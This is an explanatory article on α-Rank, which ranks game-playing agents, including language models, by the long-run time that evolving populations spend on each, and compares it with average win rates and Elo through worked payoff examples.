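# α-Rank: ranking agents in multi-agent games by evolutionary dynamics

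## Why does a table of wins and losses not settle which agent is best?

α-Rank is a method for ranking agents that play games against one another. An agent here is any trained system or program under evaluation: a version of a Go program, say, or a language model playing poker. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, introduced the method, and most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread when the members of a population copy whoever is doing well. To rank a set of agents this way, one imagines populations whose members each use one of the agents, copy more successful members, and now and then try something else. An agent's score is the share of time the populations spend on it in the long run.

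Most evaluators use a simpler method than α-Rank. They average each agent's wins or fit Elo ratings, which give each player a single number, as in chess. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-game leaderboard for language models, run by Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle, that also reports ratings on the Elo scale. The argument for α-Rank starts from the information that these simpler scores leave out.

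### From match results to a payoff table

Game theorists who work with match results treat the choice of agent as a move. A player picks an agent, the agent plays the whole match, and the player receives the result. Each agent is then one strategy in a small game built on top of the real one. For AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the strategies can be versions with different components switched on. The table entry for the full program against the version without its value network is 0.95, a win rate that Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues took from published match records in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018).

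The payoff table, also called a meta-game or an empirical game, gives each player's average result for every combination of agents. A combination that assigns one agent to each player slot is called a profile. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the approach to around 2000. The earliest worked example they found is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis, which simulated bidding strategies in a supply-chain auction. The approach was attractive because a computer can simulate an auction too complicated to write down as a textbook game. However, the table covers only the agents someone thought to include, and every entry is an estimate from a finite number of games.

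Tables also grow fast, since k agents and p player slots give k^p profiles. If the slots are interchangeable, the table only needs to record how many players use each agent. For six players and three agents, this reduces the table from 729 rows to 28.

### What averages and Elo ratings measure

In a two-player game with one winner and one loser, the payoff table is a grid of win rates. The simplest summary is each agent's average win rate, with every opponent counted equally.

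The Bradley–Terry model goes a step further and tries to predict individual match-ups. Each agent i gets a positive strength sᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

An agent with three times its opponent's strength should therefore win three games in four. An Elo rating is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, rᵢ = 400 log₁₀ sᵢ, which turns the formula into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

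Only the difference between two ratings matters. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. In the original chess version, a player's rating changes after every game by 16 or 32 points times the difference between the actual and predicted results. People who evaluate AI agents usually have all the results at once and fit all the ratings together. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit the model to Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out for chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

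The table below covers four invented agents. Each cell gives the row agent's win rate against the column agent. The Elo ratings come from a Bradley–Terry fit to an equal number of games per pair and are centred on zero.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average win rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 45% | 0.517 | +9 |
| B | 45% | – | 90% | 90% | 0.750 | +149 |
| C | 45% | 10% | – | 90% | 0.483 | −9 |
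| D | 55% | 10% | 10% | – | 0.250 | −149 |

Both summaries rank the agents B, A, C, D, but the ratings predict the wrong winner in two of the six match-ups. They imply that A should win only 31% of its games against B, when it wins 55%, and that D should win only 29% of its games against A, when it also wins 55%.

In a full round robin, where everyone plays everyone equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks agents in the same order as their average results. The best-fitting strengths make every agent's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A stronger agent in the model has a better chance than a weaker one against every third agent, so it must have more expected wins, and therefore more actual wins. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, call this agreement with the won-lost order a familiar result. Bradley–Terry is useful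 when schedules are uneven, because it then allows for the quality of the opposition.

Without D, the remaining three agents have a clear order, since A beats B and C, and B beats C. Yet B still has the higher average, 0.675 against A's 0.550, and so the higher Elo rating. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies three-player tables of this shape, in which one player beats both others by the same margin and the runner-up beats the last. Elo puts the runner-up first when the leader's margin is small and the runner-up's is large.

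Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on what it is for. B is the better choice against an opponent drawn evenly from the pool, since it wins three games in four and A wins about half, but A is the better choice against B. The average correctly measures how an agent does against an evenly drawn opponent. Three things keep it from measuring strength in general: cycles, the choice of opponents, and games that have more than two players or no single winner.

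### Cycles

A cycle, or intransitivity, occurs when one agent beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. No ordering of rock, paper and scissors agrees with every match-up, because whichever comes first loses to one of the others. Elo gives all three the same rating, so its forecast for every pairing is 50%, although paper always beats rock. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) concludes that Elo has no predictive power in such a game.

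The four-agent table has cycles too. A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A, and the same loop runs through C in place of B. Suppose three of the win rates each fall by ten points, so that A wins 45% against B instead of 55%, B wins 80% against D instead of 90%, and D wins 45% against A instead of 55%. A, B and D each gain ten points against one opponent and lose ten against another, and C's results don't change, so all the averages and Elo ratings stay the same. But the new table has no cycles. B beats everyone, A beats C and D, and C beats D, which is the order the ratings give. The same ratings also fit the original table, where that order is wrong for two match-ups, because A beats B and D beats A.

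Hamilton and colleagues point out that whenever three results form a loop, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, reversing all three leaves every player's total wins unchanged. For a given schedule, a Bradley–Terry fit depends on the results only through those totals, so its ratings cannot show which way the loop went, or that there was a loop.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) also proves that, as long as the true win rates and the frequencies with which players meet stay fixed, there is a single final set of Elo ratings even when the model's assumptions fail. An evaluator therefore sees stable numbers whether or not the assumptions hold, and can't tell from the ratings alone that something is wrong.

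Real programs can beat each other in a cycle. Tuyls and colleagues found no cycle among the versions of AlphaGo, but found one when they added Zen, an older commercial Go program. In the win rates that Balduzzi and colleagues give, AlphaGo with only its value network beat AlphaGo with only its policy network 70% of the time, the policy version won every game against Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Elo ratings for these programs wrongly favoured the policy version over the value version and the value version over Zen.

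When agents beat each other in a loop, a standard approach in game theory is to look for a stable mixture of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player, possibly randomised, such that no player gains by changing only their own. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random a third of the time.

### The choice of opponents

An agent's average win rate depends on which opponents are in the pool. Without B, the averages in the four-agent pool become 0.675 for C, 0.500 for A and 0.325 for D, so C ranks first. With B included, C falls behind A, even though neither agent has changed and A beats C 55% of the time in both cases. The order changes because B is C's worst match-up, beating it 90% of the time, while A has little trouble against B.

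Adding agents can distort an evaluation as much as removing them. Near-copies are the easiest way to do this by accident, since a laboratory often enters several versions of the same system. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents in a clear order, where the best beats the worst 90% of the time. With ten copies of the middle agent in the pool, Elo's predicted win rate for the best agent against the worst falls to 63%.

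It is unclear how much this matters in practice, and some evidence favours Elo. *SocialGym* (2026), a benchmark in which language models compete against each other in 18 games, split each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker groups and fitted ratings against each group separately. A model's rating moved by only 8 points on average, and the observed win rate was within two percentage points of the forecast in 21 of 25 cases. This is good evidence that a pool with mostly weak or mostly strong opponents would not have distorted those ratings much. It is weaker evidence about cycles, because a model's win rate against a whole group can hide a bad match-up against one opponent in it.

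*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) also reports fairly favorable results for Elo. It compares methods by how quickly each approaches the true ranking as results come in. Elo was consistently reliable despite its known theoretical failures, though a newer voting-based method beat it on data from Atari-playing agents. But the test measures distance from a true ranking, so it assumes that one exists, and a cycle puts that assumption in doubt.

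### More than two players, or no single winner

Even in a two-player game, there is often more than one reasonable way to measure winning. In the poker section of Kaggle's Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, ranked ten language models by money won per hundred hands, the usual measure in poker. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished eighth. Grok 4 came third despite having a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, partly because it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, and by large margins. Ranking the models by matches won would change the order. Both measures are valid and a payoff table can hold either, so whoever builds the table has to choose between them.

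Match-ups become harder to define when a game has more players. Werewolf, another of the Game Arena games, has eight players. Two are secretly werewolves and the rest are villagers, some with special powers, and each side wins or loses as a team. A model's raw win rate therefore mixes its skill with the luck of which role it drew, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues dropped Elo for that game and used a game-theoretic method that rates each role separately.

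The more common response is to convert the results back into pairs. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), a benchmark built on strategy board games, turns each final placing into a set of pairwise wins, so that finishing first of three counts as beating two opponents, and then fits Bradley–Terry ratings. This is convenient but loses information, because whether B finishes ahead of A in a three-player game may depend on who the third player is. Four agents can fill three interchangeable seats in 20 ways if an agent may take more than one seat, and the fit reduces the results from all of these line-ups to four ratings.

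In some games, such as negotiation, both players can do well or both can end up with nothing. The ten-game suite that Plomecka and colleagues describe includes a bargaining game of this kind, but the overall leaderboard records every episode as a win, a draw or a loss. A deal that leaves both sides better off can therefore only count as a win for one of them or a draw.

### A different question

Ranking agents by wins requires a rule for counting wins and a weight for each opponent. A plain average weights all opponents equally, whether or not anyone would choose to use them. α-Rank instead considers what players would do if they could switch agents. Suppose everyone in the four-agent game uses B. A player who switches to A has the edge, so others have reason to copy. Once everyone uses A, a player who switches to D has the edge, and D in turn loses heavily to B and C. The population never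 settles on one agent, but it may well spend much more time on some agents than on others. Omidshafiei and colleagues use the share of time spent on each agent as its score.

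## How is a ranking computed from the time populations spend on each agent?

In the four-agent game, A displaces B, D displaces A, and both B and C displace D. To turn these takeovers into scores, α-Rank first computes how likely each one is, then what fraction of its time a population spends on each agent if the takeovers continue forever. The only inputs are the payoff table and two settings, the population size m and the selection strength α.

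### Copying and mutation

A single population is enough for a two-player game in which the players are interchangeable. Each of its m members uses one of the agents. At every step, two members meet at random. One of them, the learner, compares its payoff with the other's and either copies the other's agent or keeps its own. Very rarely, the learner instead switches to a random agent and becomes a mutant.

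The payoffs come from the match-up between the two members. When a user of A meets a user of B, A's payoff is 0.55 and B's is 0.45. The chance that the learner copies is

P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (other member's payoff − learner's payoff))).

This is the logistic curve, which is also used in the Elo formula and known in physics as the Fermi distribution. α sets its steepness. At α = 0, a user switches with probability 0.5 whatever the payoffs. At α = 10, a B user who meets an A user switches with probability 0.731, while an A user who meets a B user switches with probability 0.269. Members therefore tend to copy the better agent but sometimes copy the worse one. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that other copying rules are possible, but they chose this one because earlier studies of single populations used it widely and because it leads to a simple formula for the chance of a takeover.

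### Why at most one population is mixed

A population of 50 members, each using one of four agents, can have 23,426 different compositions. With two such populations, one for each player in a game, there are about 549 million combinations. Calculating the long-run behaviour of a process with that many states is too much work for a comparison of four agents.

When mutation is rare, almost all possible mixtures of agents in a population can be ignored. Without mutation, every population would end up uniform, with all its members on one agent, because copying cannot bring back an agent that no member uses any more. Omidshafiei and colleagues let the mutation rate shrink towards zero, a limit that Drew Fudenberg and Lorens Imhof had analysed in 2006. In that limit, a mutant's agent either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next mutant appears, so a population never contains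 more than two agents. In games with several populations, the others stay uniform while one population has a mutant, because no mutant appears in them during that time.

The model can then leave out the mixed states and jump from one uniform state to the next, which reduces the number of states from 23,426 to four. Each member's payoff also becomes a single entry in the payoff table, instead of an average over every opponent it might meet. However, the model has no state for a lasting mixture of agents, such as the equal mix that forms the Nash equilibrium of Rock-Paper-Scissors. The closest it comes is a population that rotates through rock, paper and scissors.

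### The chance that a mutant takes over

Suppose p of the m members use the mutant's agent and the rest use the old one. Let Δ be the mutant agent's payoff minus the old agent's payoff. The number p rises by one when the learner is a user of the old agent, meets a user of the new one and copies it. It falls by one when the roles are the other way round. Both kinds of meeting have the same probability, p(m − p) / (m(m − 1)), so only the copying step makes a difference:

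chance of a rise = p(m − p) / (m(m − 1)) × 1 / (1 + e^(−αΔ)),

chance of a fall = p(m − p) / (m(m − 1)) × 1 / (1 + e^(αΔ)).

Dividing the chance of a fall by the chance of a rise gives r = e^(−αΔ). This ratio does not depend on p, so it stays the same as the mutant's agent spreads.

Now let h(p) be the chance that the mutant's agent eventually takes over, starting from p copies. With no copies left it cannot, so h(0) = 0, and with m copies it already has, so h(m) = 1. In between, the next change is a rise with probability 1/(1 + r) and a fall with probability r/(1 + r). That gives

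h(p) = [h(p + 1) + r × h(p − 1)] / (1 + r),

which rearranges to

h(p + 1) − h(p) = r × [h(p) − h(p − 1)].

Each extra copy therefore raises the chance of a takeover by r times as much as the copy before it did. The increases are h(1), r × h(1), r² × h(1) and so on up to r^(m−1) × h(1), and together they must add up to h(m) = 1. Summing the geometric series gives the chance for a single mutant:

h(1) = 1 / (1 + r + r² + … + r^(m−1)) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)).

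This is the fixation probability, usually written ρ. If the two agents have equal payoffs, r is 1, all m terms of the sum are 1, and ρ is 1/m. Each of the m members is then equally likely to be the one whose agent the whole population ends up using.

For a population of 50 and α = 10, the win rates in the four-agent table lead to these values:

| Mutant's win rate against the old agent | Payoff gap Δ | Chance that a user of the old agent copies the mutant | Fixation probability ρ |
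|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.0003 | below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ |
| 45% | −0.1 | 0.269 | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| 55% | +0.1 | 0.731 | 0.632 |
| 90% | +0.8 | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |

A single mutant with a 55% win rate fails to take over the population more than a third of the time. Nearly all of that risk comes at the start, when one unlucky step can wipe it out. With two copies, the chance of a takeover is already 0.865, and with five it is 0.993. Population size hardly affects a mutant with an advantage. At a 55% win rate, a single mutant's takeover probability, ρ, is 0.632 with either ten or fifty members. But at a 45% win rate, ρ falls from about 8 in 100,000 with ten members to 3 × 10⁻²² with fifty.

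The formula is this simple because the payoff gap stays the same as the mutant's agent spreads, since each payoff comes from one match-up between two members. Omidshafiei and colleagues mention an alternative in which members know the make-up of the whole population, so that a member's payoff can be its average against everyone else. For win rates, this has almost the same effect as halving α. If the mutant's agent wins a share w of its games against the old agent, and copies of the same agent split their games evenly, the gap is m(w − ½)/(m − 1) however many copies there are. With 50 members and a 55% win rate, that is 0.051 instead of 0.10. The choice matters much more in games where both players can do well together.

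### From takeovers to long-run shares

With only uniform states left, the process is a Markov chain, meaning a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The states are the agents, and each step is the arrival of one mutant. A mutant is equally likely to use any of the n − 1 other agents, so the probability of moving from agent i to agent j is

C(i → j) = ρ(i → j) / (n − 1),

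and the population stays with agent i with whatever probability remains. For the four-agent game, at m = 50 and α = 10, the transition matrix C is:

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.789 | 0 | 0 | 0.211 |
| B | 0.211 | 0.789 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.211 | 0.333 | 0.456 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 |

The entry from A to D is 0.211, a third of 0.632, because a mutant in a population of A users has a one-in-three chance of using D, and a D mutant takes over with probability 0.632. The zeros stand for probabilities below 10⁻²¹.

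Under the logistic copying rule, even a much worse mutant has some chance of taking over, so the population can get from any agent to any other. A Markov chain with finitely many states and this property has exactly one stationary distribution, which is a set of shares, one per state, that a further step of the process leaves unchanged. The shares are also the proportions of time the process spends in each state in the long run, wherever it starts. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that this distribution exists and is unique for any game with finite payoffs, which guarantees a ranking. Uniqueness can fail if α becomes infinite, because some of the probabilities are then exactly zero. For that case, *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) uses a slightly perturbed version of the transition matrix.

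The shares are the solution to a set of linear equations. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, write the condition as πC = π, where π is the list of shares, and require the shares to sum to one. The shares in Rock-Paper-Scissors can be found without algebra. Each of the three agents loses to exactly one other, by the same margin, so the population leaves each of them equally fast and spends a third of its time on each.

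### The four-agent game

In the long run, the population must arrive at each agent as often as it leaves. Writing π_A for the share of time on A, and so on, and dropping the common factor of one third and the negligible probabilities, this gives one balance equation for each agent. Departures are on the left and arrivals on the right:

A: 0.632 π_A = 0.632 π_B + 0.632 π_C

B: 0.632 π_B = 0.9997 π_C + 0.9997 π_D

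C: (0.632 + 0.9997) π_C = 0.9997 π_D

D: (0.9997 + 0.9997) π_D = 0.632 π_A

Any one of these equations follows from the other three, so it is easiest to express every share in terms of π_D. The equation for C gives π_C = 0.613 π_D. The equation for B then gives π_B = 2.550 π_D, and the equation for D gives π_A = 3.163 π_D. The four shares add up to 7.326 π_D and must sum to one, so π_D = 1/7.326.

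The scores are A 0.432, B 0.348, D 0.137 and C 0.084.

One can check these shares by following the population from agent to agent. From A it can only move to D, and it waits about 4.7 mutations on average for a D mutant to take over. It stays at D for only 1.5 mutations, because B and C mutants almost always take over, and it is equally likely to move to either. From B it can only return to A, after about 4.7 mutations. From C it moves to B 61% of the time and to A otherwise, after about 1.8 mutations. A round trip from A takes about 11 mutations on average, and the population spends 4.7 of them, or 43%, at A.

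This also explains why D ranks above C, even though D loses 90% of its games against both B and C and its average win rate is half of C's. D is the only agent that beats A, so the population goes through D on every round trip and through C on only half of them. D's higher score means that the population spends more time on D than on C, not that D would be a better choice against an opponent drawn from the pool.

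α-Rank also orders the top two agents differently from average win rate and Elo, which put B first. In this version of α-Rank, the size of a win matters only through the fixation probability, which can't exceed 1. B's 90% win rate against C and D therefore makes a mutant only about 1.6 times as likely to take over as A's 55% wins do. Those wins also don't help B once the population has reached A, because then all that matters is which mutants can displace A, and B can't.

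### One population for each player slot

In many games, the players have different roles or interests. In the board game Scotland Yard, for instance, one player is a fugitive and the rest are detectives. A strong detective program may be useless as the fugitive, so it makes no sense for players in one role to copy programs from the other.

Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore use a separate population for each player slot. One member of each population joins each match, and members compare payoffs and copy only within their own population. A state of the process is now a profile. A mutation introduces a different agent into one population, where it either takes over or dies out while the other populations stay the same.

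Rowland and colleagues write the whole rule in one line. If profile t differs from profile s only in the agent that player k uses, then

C(s → t) = η × (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)), with Δ = Mₖ(t) − Mₖ(s).

Mₖ is player k's payoff, and η is one divided by the number of single-agent changes possible from a profile. If two players each have four agents, each player can switch to three others, so η is 1/6. If Δ is zero, the transition probability is η/m. Profiles that differ in more than one slot have no direct transition between them.

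The payoff gap Δ is the difference between the switching player's payoffs before and after the switch, against the same opponents. The switch's effect on other players enters the calculation only through how they respond later.

The standard small example is Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but player 1 prefers the opera (O) and player 2 prefers the movies (M). Wellman and colleagues give the payoffs for the same game under the name Bach or Stravinsky, with player 1's payoff listed before player 2's:

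| | Player 2 chooses O | Player 2 chooses M |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses O | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses M | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Omidshafiei and colleagues first show this game with m = 50 and α = 0.1. From (M, O), where each player has gone to the other's favourite, either player gains 3 by switching, and the fixation probability is 0.259, about 13 times the 1/50 for a mutant with no advantage. From (O, M), where each has gone to their own favourite, either player gains 2 by switching, and the fixation probability is 0.181. Switching away from a matched profile costs the player 2 or 3, and the fixation probabilities are much lower, about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million respectively.

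The shares follow from the ratio between the fixation probabilities of opposite switches. If a switch gains a player Δ, the switch back loses Δ, and its fixation probability is e^(−(m−1)αΔ) times that of the switch forward. This factor is e^(−9.8), or about 0.00006, for the gain of 2, and e^(−14.7), or about 0.0000004, for the gain of 3. In this game the flows between each pair of neighbouring profiles cancel out, so these factors are also the shares of (O, M) and (M, O) relative to either matched profile. The mismatched profiles therefore get almost no share, and by symmetry (O, O) and (M, M) get 0.5 each. One caption in the paper misprints (M, M) as (M, O), but the results table is correct.

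Although the opera and the movies each score 0.5 in Battle of the Sexes, the populations rarely switch between them. At these settings, the chance of leaving (O, O) is about 5 in a million per mutation, so the populations stay there for around 200,000 mutations on average. The round trip in the four-agent game takes eleven mutations. Both games have well-defined long-run shares, but in Battle of the Sexes the populations switch so rarely that what anyone saw would depend on the starting point.

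Payoffs affect the ranking only through the gains from switching, so some large payoff changes leave it the same. Suppose player 1 receives an extra 10 whenever player 2 chooses the opera. Player 1 now gets 13 at (O, O) and 2 at (M, M), but the bonus is the same whatever player 1 chooses, so no gap Δ changes for either player. The two profiles still get 0.5 each.

### Scores for profiles and scores for agents

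With one population per slot, the stationary distribution ranks profiles, not individual agents. For example, OpenSpiel, DeepMind's open-source library of games, includes an example that applies α-Rank to three-player Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game with a four-card deck. Each slot has four agents, numbered 0 to 3 by the number of training rounds they have had, which makes 64 profiles. The top profile is (2, 3, 3) with a score of 0.22, followed by (3, 3, 3) with 0.14 and (3, 2, 3) with 0.12.

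To measure how good an agent is in a particular slot, an evaluator adds up the scores of all the profiles in which it fills that slot. Omidshafiei and colleagues list the top twelve profiles for this game, which account for 0.84 of the time. The top profile has agent 2 as player 1, and someone looking only at that profile would think agent 2 was clearly the best choice for the slot. Within the top twelve, however, agents 2 and 3 tie at 0.40 each as player 1. As player 3, agent 3 has 0.74, far more than any other agent.

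If the same agents can fill every slot, one can go on to average over the slots. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, do this to compare 16 search algorithms on more than 400 games. In a game with N players, the score of agent k is

score(k) = (1/N) × the sum, over all N slots, of π(s) for every profile s that has agent k in that slot.

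With two players, an agent's score is half its row total plus half its column total in the grid of profile scores. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) uses this formula under the name AlphaRank, but gets the profile scores from a different process. In that process, the chance of a switch grows exponentially with the payoff gain, and there is no population for a mutant to take over. Scores with this name can therefore differ even when they come from the same payoff table.

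Averaging loses information about which agents go together. In Battle of the Sexes, O and M each score 0.5, the same scores they would get if the populations spent a quarter of their time at every profile. The averages therefore hide the most important thing about the game, which is that the players nearly always match. For cooperative tasks it is often better to keep the ranking of profiles. Koliou and Vouros do this for agents that solve a graph-colouring puzzle together, because they want to find combinations of playing styles that hold up over time.

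### Head to head, or against the same opponents

One can analyze a two-player game with interchangeable players using either a single population or a separate population for each player. Omidshafiei and colleagues prove that the general model includes the single-population model, in the sense that all its equations carry over once the head-to-head results replace the payoffs. However, the two versions generally give different scores.

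With one population, Δ is the gap between the two agents' results when they play each other, while with a population per slot, it is the gap between their results against whichever agent the other population is using.

The two-population version of the four-agent game has 16 profiles. Unlike the one-population version, it requires each agent's win rate against a copy of itself, assumed here to be one half. At m = 50 and α = 10, the highest-scoring profiles are (B, B) with 0.179, (A, A) with 0.153, and (A, B) and (B, A) with 0.135 each. B's score is the sum of the scores of the four profiles in which player 1 uses B, which is 0.179 + 0.135 + 0.032 + 0.040 = 0.386. The total for player 2 is the same, so the two totals don't need to be averaged.

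| Agent | Average win rate | α-Rank, one population | α-Rank, two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.517 | 0.432 | 0.373 |
| B | 0.750 | 0.348 | 0.386 |
| C | 0.483 | 0.084 | 0.096 |
| D | 0.250 | 0.137 | 0.146 |

B now ranks first because the other population sometimes uses a weak agent, and B beats weak agents more often than A does. In a single population, B can never displace A because it wins only 45% of their games. With two populations, B can displace A while the other population is using C or D. Against C, for example, A wins 55% of its games and B wins 90%, so a B mutant in a population of A users takes over with probability 0.970.

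The lead is narrow, 0.386 against 0.373, and neither version is wrong. The head-to-head comparison is natural for a contest in which agents replace one another by beating one another. If each player is choosing an agent to use against an opponent, the comparison should hold the opponent fixed, as in the definition of a profitable change of strategy in Nash equilibrium.

When players have shared interests, the versions can give completely different scores. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose to go after a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, they get 4 each, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 1 whatever the other does. When a hare hunter meets a stag hunter, the hare hunter gets 1 and the stag hunter gets 0, so hare hunting almost always spreads through a population of stag hunters. With one population, at m = 50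 and α = 10, hare gets a score of almost 1.

With two populations, a player who gives up the stag while the other continues goes from 4 to 1, so mutants almost never take over. Leaving the profile in which both hunt hares is also hard, but vastly more likely, because the player who switches loses only 1. The populations therefore spend practically all their time in the profile in which both hunt the stag. The same payoff table gives opposite rankings for one and two populations because the one-population version counts only meetings between users of different agents, and so ignores the 4 that stag hunters earn with each other.

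An evaluator can end up using one version without having chosen it. OpenSpiel's example code checks whether a two-player game is symmetric and, if it is, automatically runs a single population. For win rates, this default may have as little effect as it does in the four-agent game. But for negotiation, or any other game in which two copies of an agent can do well together, head-to-head comparison can rank the least cooperative agent first.

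## What does the selection strength change, and how should it be set?

The single-population scores for the four-agent game came from one setting, α = 10. Other values of α change the scores and sometimes the order. For a population of 50, they are:

| α | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | four-way tie |
| 0.1 | 0.304 | 0.555 | 0.091 | 0.050 | B, A, C, D |
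| 1 | 0.476 | 0.447 | 0.036 | 0.041 | A, B, D, C |
| 10 | 0.432 | 0.348 | 0.084 | 0.137 | A, B, D, C |
| limit of large α | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 | A, B, D, C |

At α = 0.1, the order is the same as for average win rate and Elo. As α rises, D passes C at about 0.52 and A passes B at about 0.66. Above that, the order stays the same, although the scores continue to change.

### Low α gives the average win rate

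When αΔ is small, the fixation probability is approximately

ρ ≈ (1/m) × (1 + (m − 1)αΔ/2).

All takeovers are then almost equally likely, and each payoff gap tilts the odds in proportion to its size. Putting this into the balance equations for n agents and dropping terms in α² gives

share of agent i ≈ 1/n + (m − 1)α/n² × (sum of agent i's payoff gaps against the others).

An agent with a higher average win rate has a larger sum of gaps. So if α is small enough, single-population α-Rank orders the agents by average win rate, whether or not they form cycles. An evaluator who wants that order can get it without simulating any populations.

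Whether α is small enough depends on the units of the payoffs, because α only appears multiplied by a payoff gap. Switching from dollars to cents has the same effect as making α 100 times larger. Win rates can differ by at most 1, so α = 0.1 gives fairly weak selection when payoffs are win rates. If payoffs are poker chips and one agent out-earns another by 50, the same α gives a mutant playing the better agent a 99% chance of taking over the population.

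### High α leaves only who beats whom

As α grows, the fixation probability approaches 1 for any mutant with an advantage and 0 for any mutant with a disadvantage, so winning 51% of games comes to count as much as winning 99%. At α = 10, a mutant that wins 51% of its games takes over with probability 0.18, while one that wins 99% does so with probability above 0.999. At α = 1,000, both are practically certain to take over.

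The process becomes a random walk. From each agent, the population moves to a randomly chosen agent that beats it, and it waits longer at agents that few others beat. The balance equation for each agent then simplifies to

share of agent i × number of agents that beat i = sum of the shares of the agents that i beats.

For the four agents this gives A = B + C, B = C + D, 2C = D and 2D = A, so the shares are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 1 : 2.

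B's win rate against C and D could fall from 90% to 51% without changing any of these equations. B's average win rate would drop from 0.750 to 0.490, below A's, but its score would still be 0.3. An advantage of the limit is that the units of the payoffs don't matter. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that multiplying all payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the underlying chain unchanged, which they consider desirable.

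The α-Rank paper illustrates the effect on payoff margins with a biased version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which the Nash equilibrium plays rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. One set of payoffs with this equilibrium gives the winner 1 when rock beats scissors, 0.5 when paper beats rock and 0.1 when scissors beat paper, and the loser loses the same amount. In a population of 50, the shares for rock, paper and scissors are 0.192, 0.668 and 0.140 at α = 1. Paper is far ahead because only scissors can displace it, and they beat it by just 0.1. At α = 10 the shares are 0.317, 0.366 and 0.317, and as α goes to infinity all three approach 1/3.

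The three-way tie describes populations whose members notice the smallest difference in payoff and always act on it. Omidshafiei and colleagues consider the tie correct because, in such populations, a rare mutant can completely displace any of the three strategies, again and again. If members sometimes ignore a difference of 0.2, the population spends more time playing paper, which the tie doesn't show.

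### The jump at 50%

Because scores in the limit don't depend on margins, they are very sensitive to which side of 50% a win rate falls on. If A wins 51% of its games against B instead of 55%, the scores in the limit don't change, and B still gets 0.3. If A wins 49%, B beats everyone. The population then never leaves B once it gets there, so B scores 1 and the other three tie at 0, even though A beats C and C beats D.

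At α = 0.1, the same two-point change moves B's score only from 0.614 to 0.643. Pieroth and Bichler (2022) prove in *α-Rank-Collections* that for any finite α the scores change smoothly with the payoffs, and note that the limiting scores may not. Smooth changes can still be steep, and at α = 10 the two-point change takes B from 0.651 to almost exactly 1.

With a very low α, the ranking adds nothing to the average win rate. A moderate α takes margins into account, but the order can depend on the value chosen. The infinite-α limit removes that dependence but ignores margins, so sampling errors in win rates near 50% can overturn the ranking. Omidshafiei and colleagues choose the limit because it links the scores to the sink components, the groups of profiles that populations cannot leave through switches that give an equal or higher payoff.

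### Tournaments and web pages

The random walk in the infinite-α limit is older than α-Rank. It works like a club table where the winner stays on. A random challenger plays whoever holds the table, and the winner holds it next. If the better player always wins, each player's long-run share of time at the table equals its infinite-α score. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine votes or match results into a decision, call this the Markov method for ranking a tournament. It dates back at least to a 1969 paper by the statistician Henry Daniels, and Giora Slutzki and Oscar Volij later found axioms that only this method satisfies.

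These scores are also called "fair bets". Suppose each player has a fixed stake, which it pays to anyone who beats it. The balance equation above is the condition for every player to break even in a full round robin, and the scores are the stakes that satisfy it.

The tournament version can use margins if the challenger replaces the incumbent with probability equal to its win rate. The four agents then score B 0.472, A 0.270, C 0.164 and D 0.094, the same order as their average win rates. This version needs no α, but it ranks B above A, whereas α-Rank ranks A above B at larger values of α.

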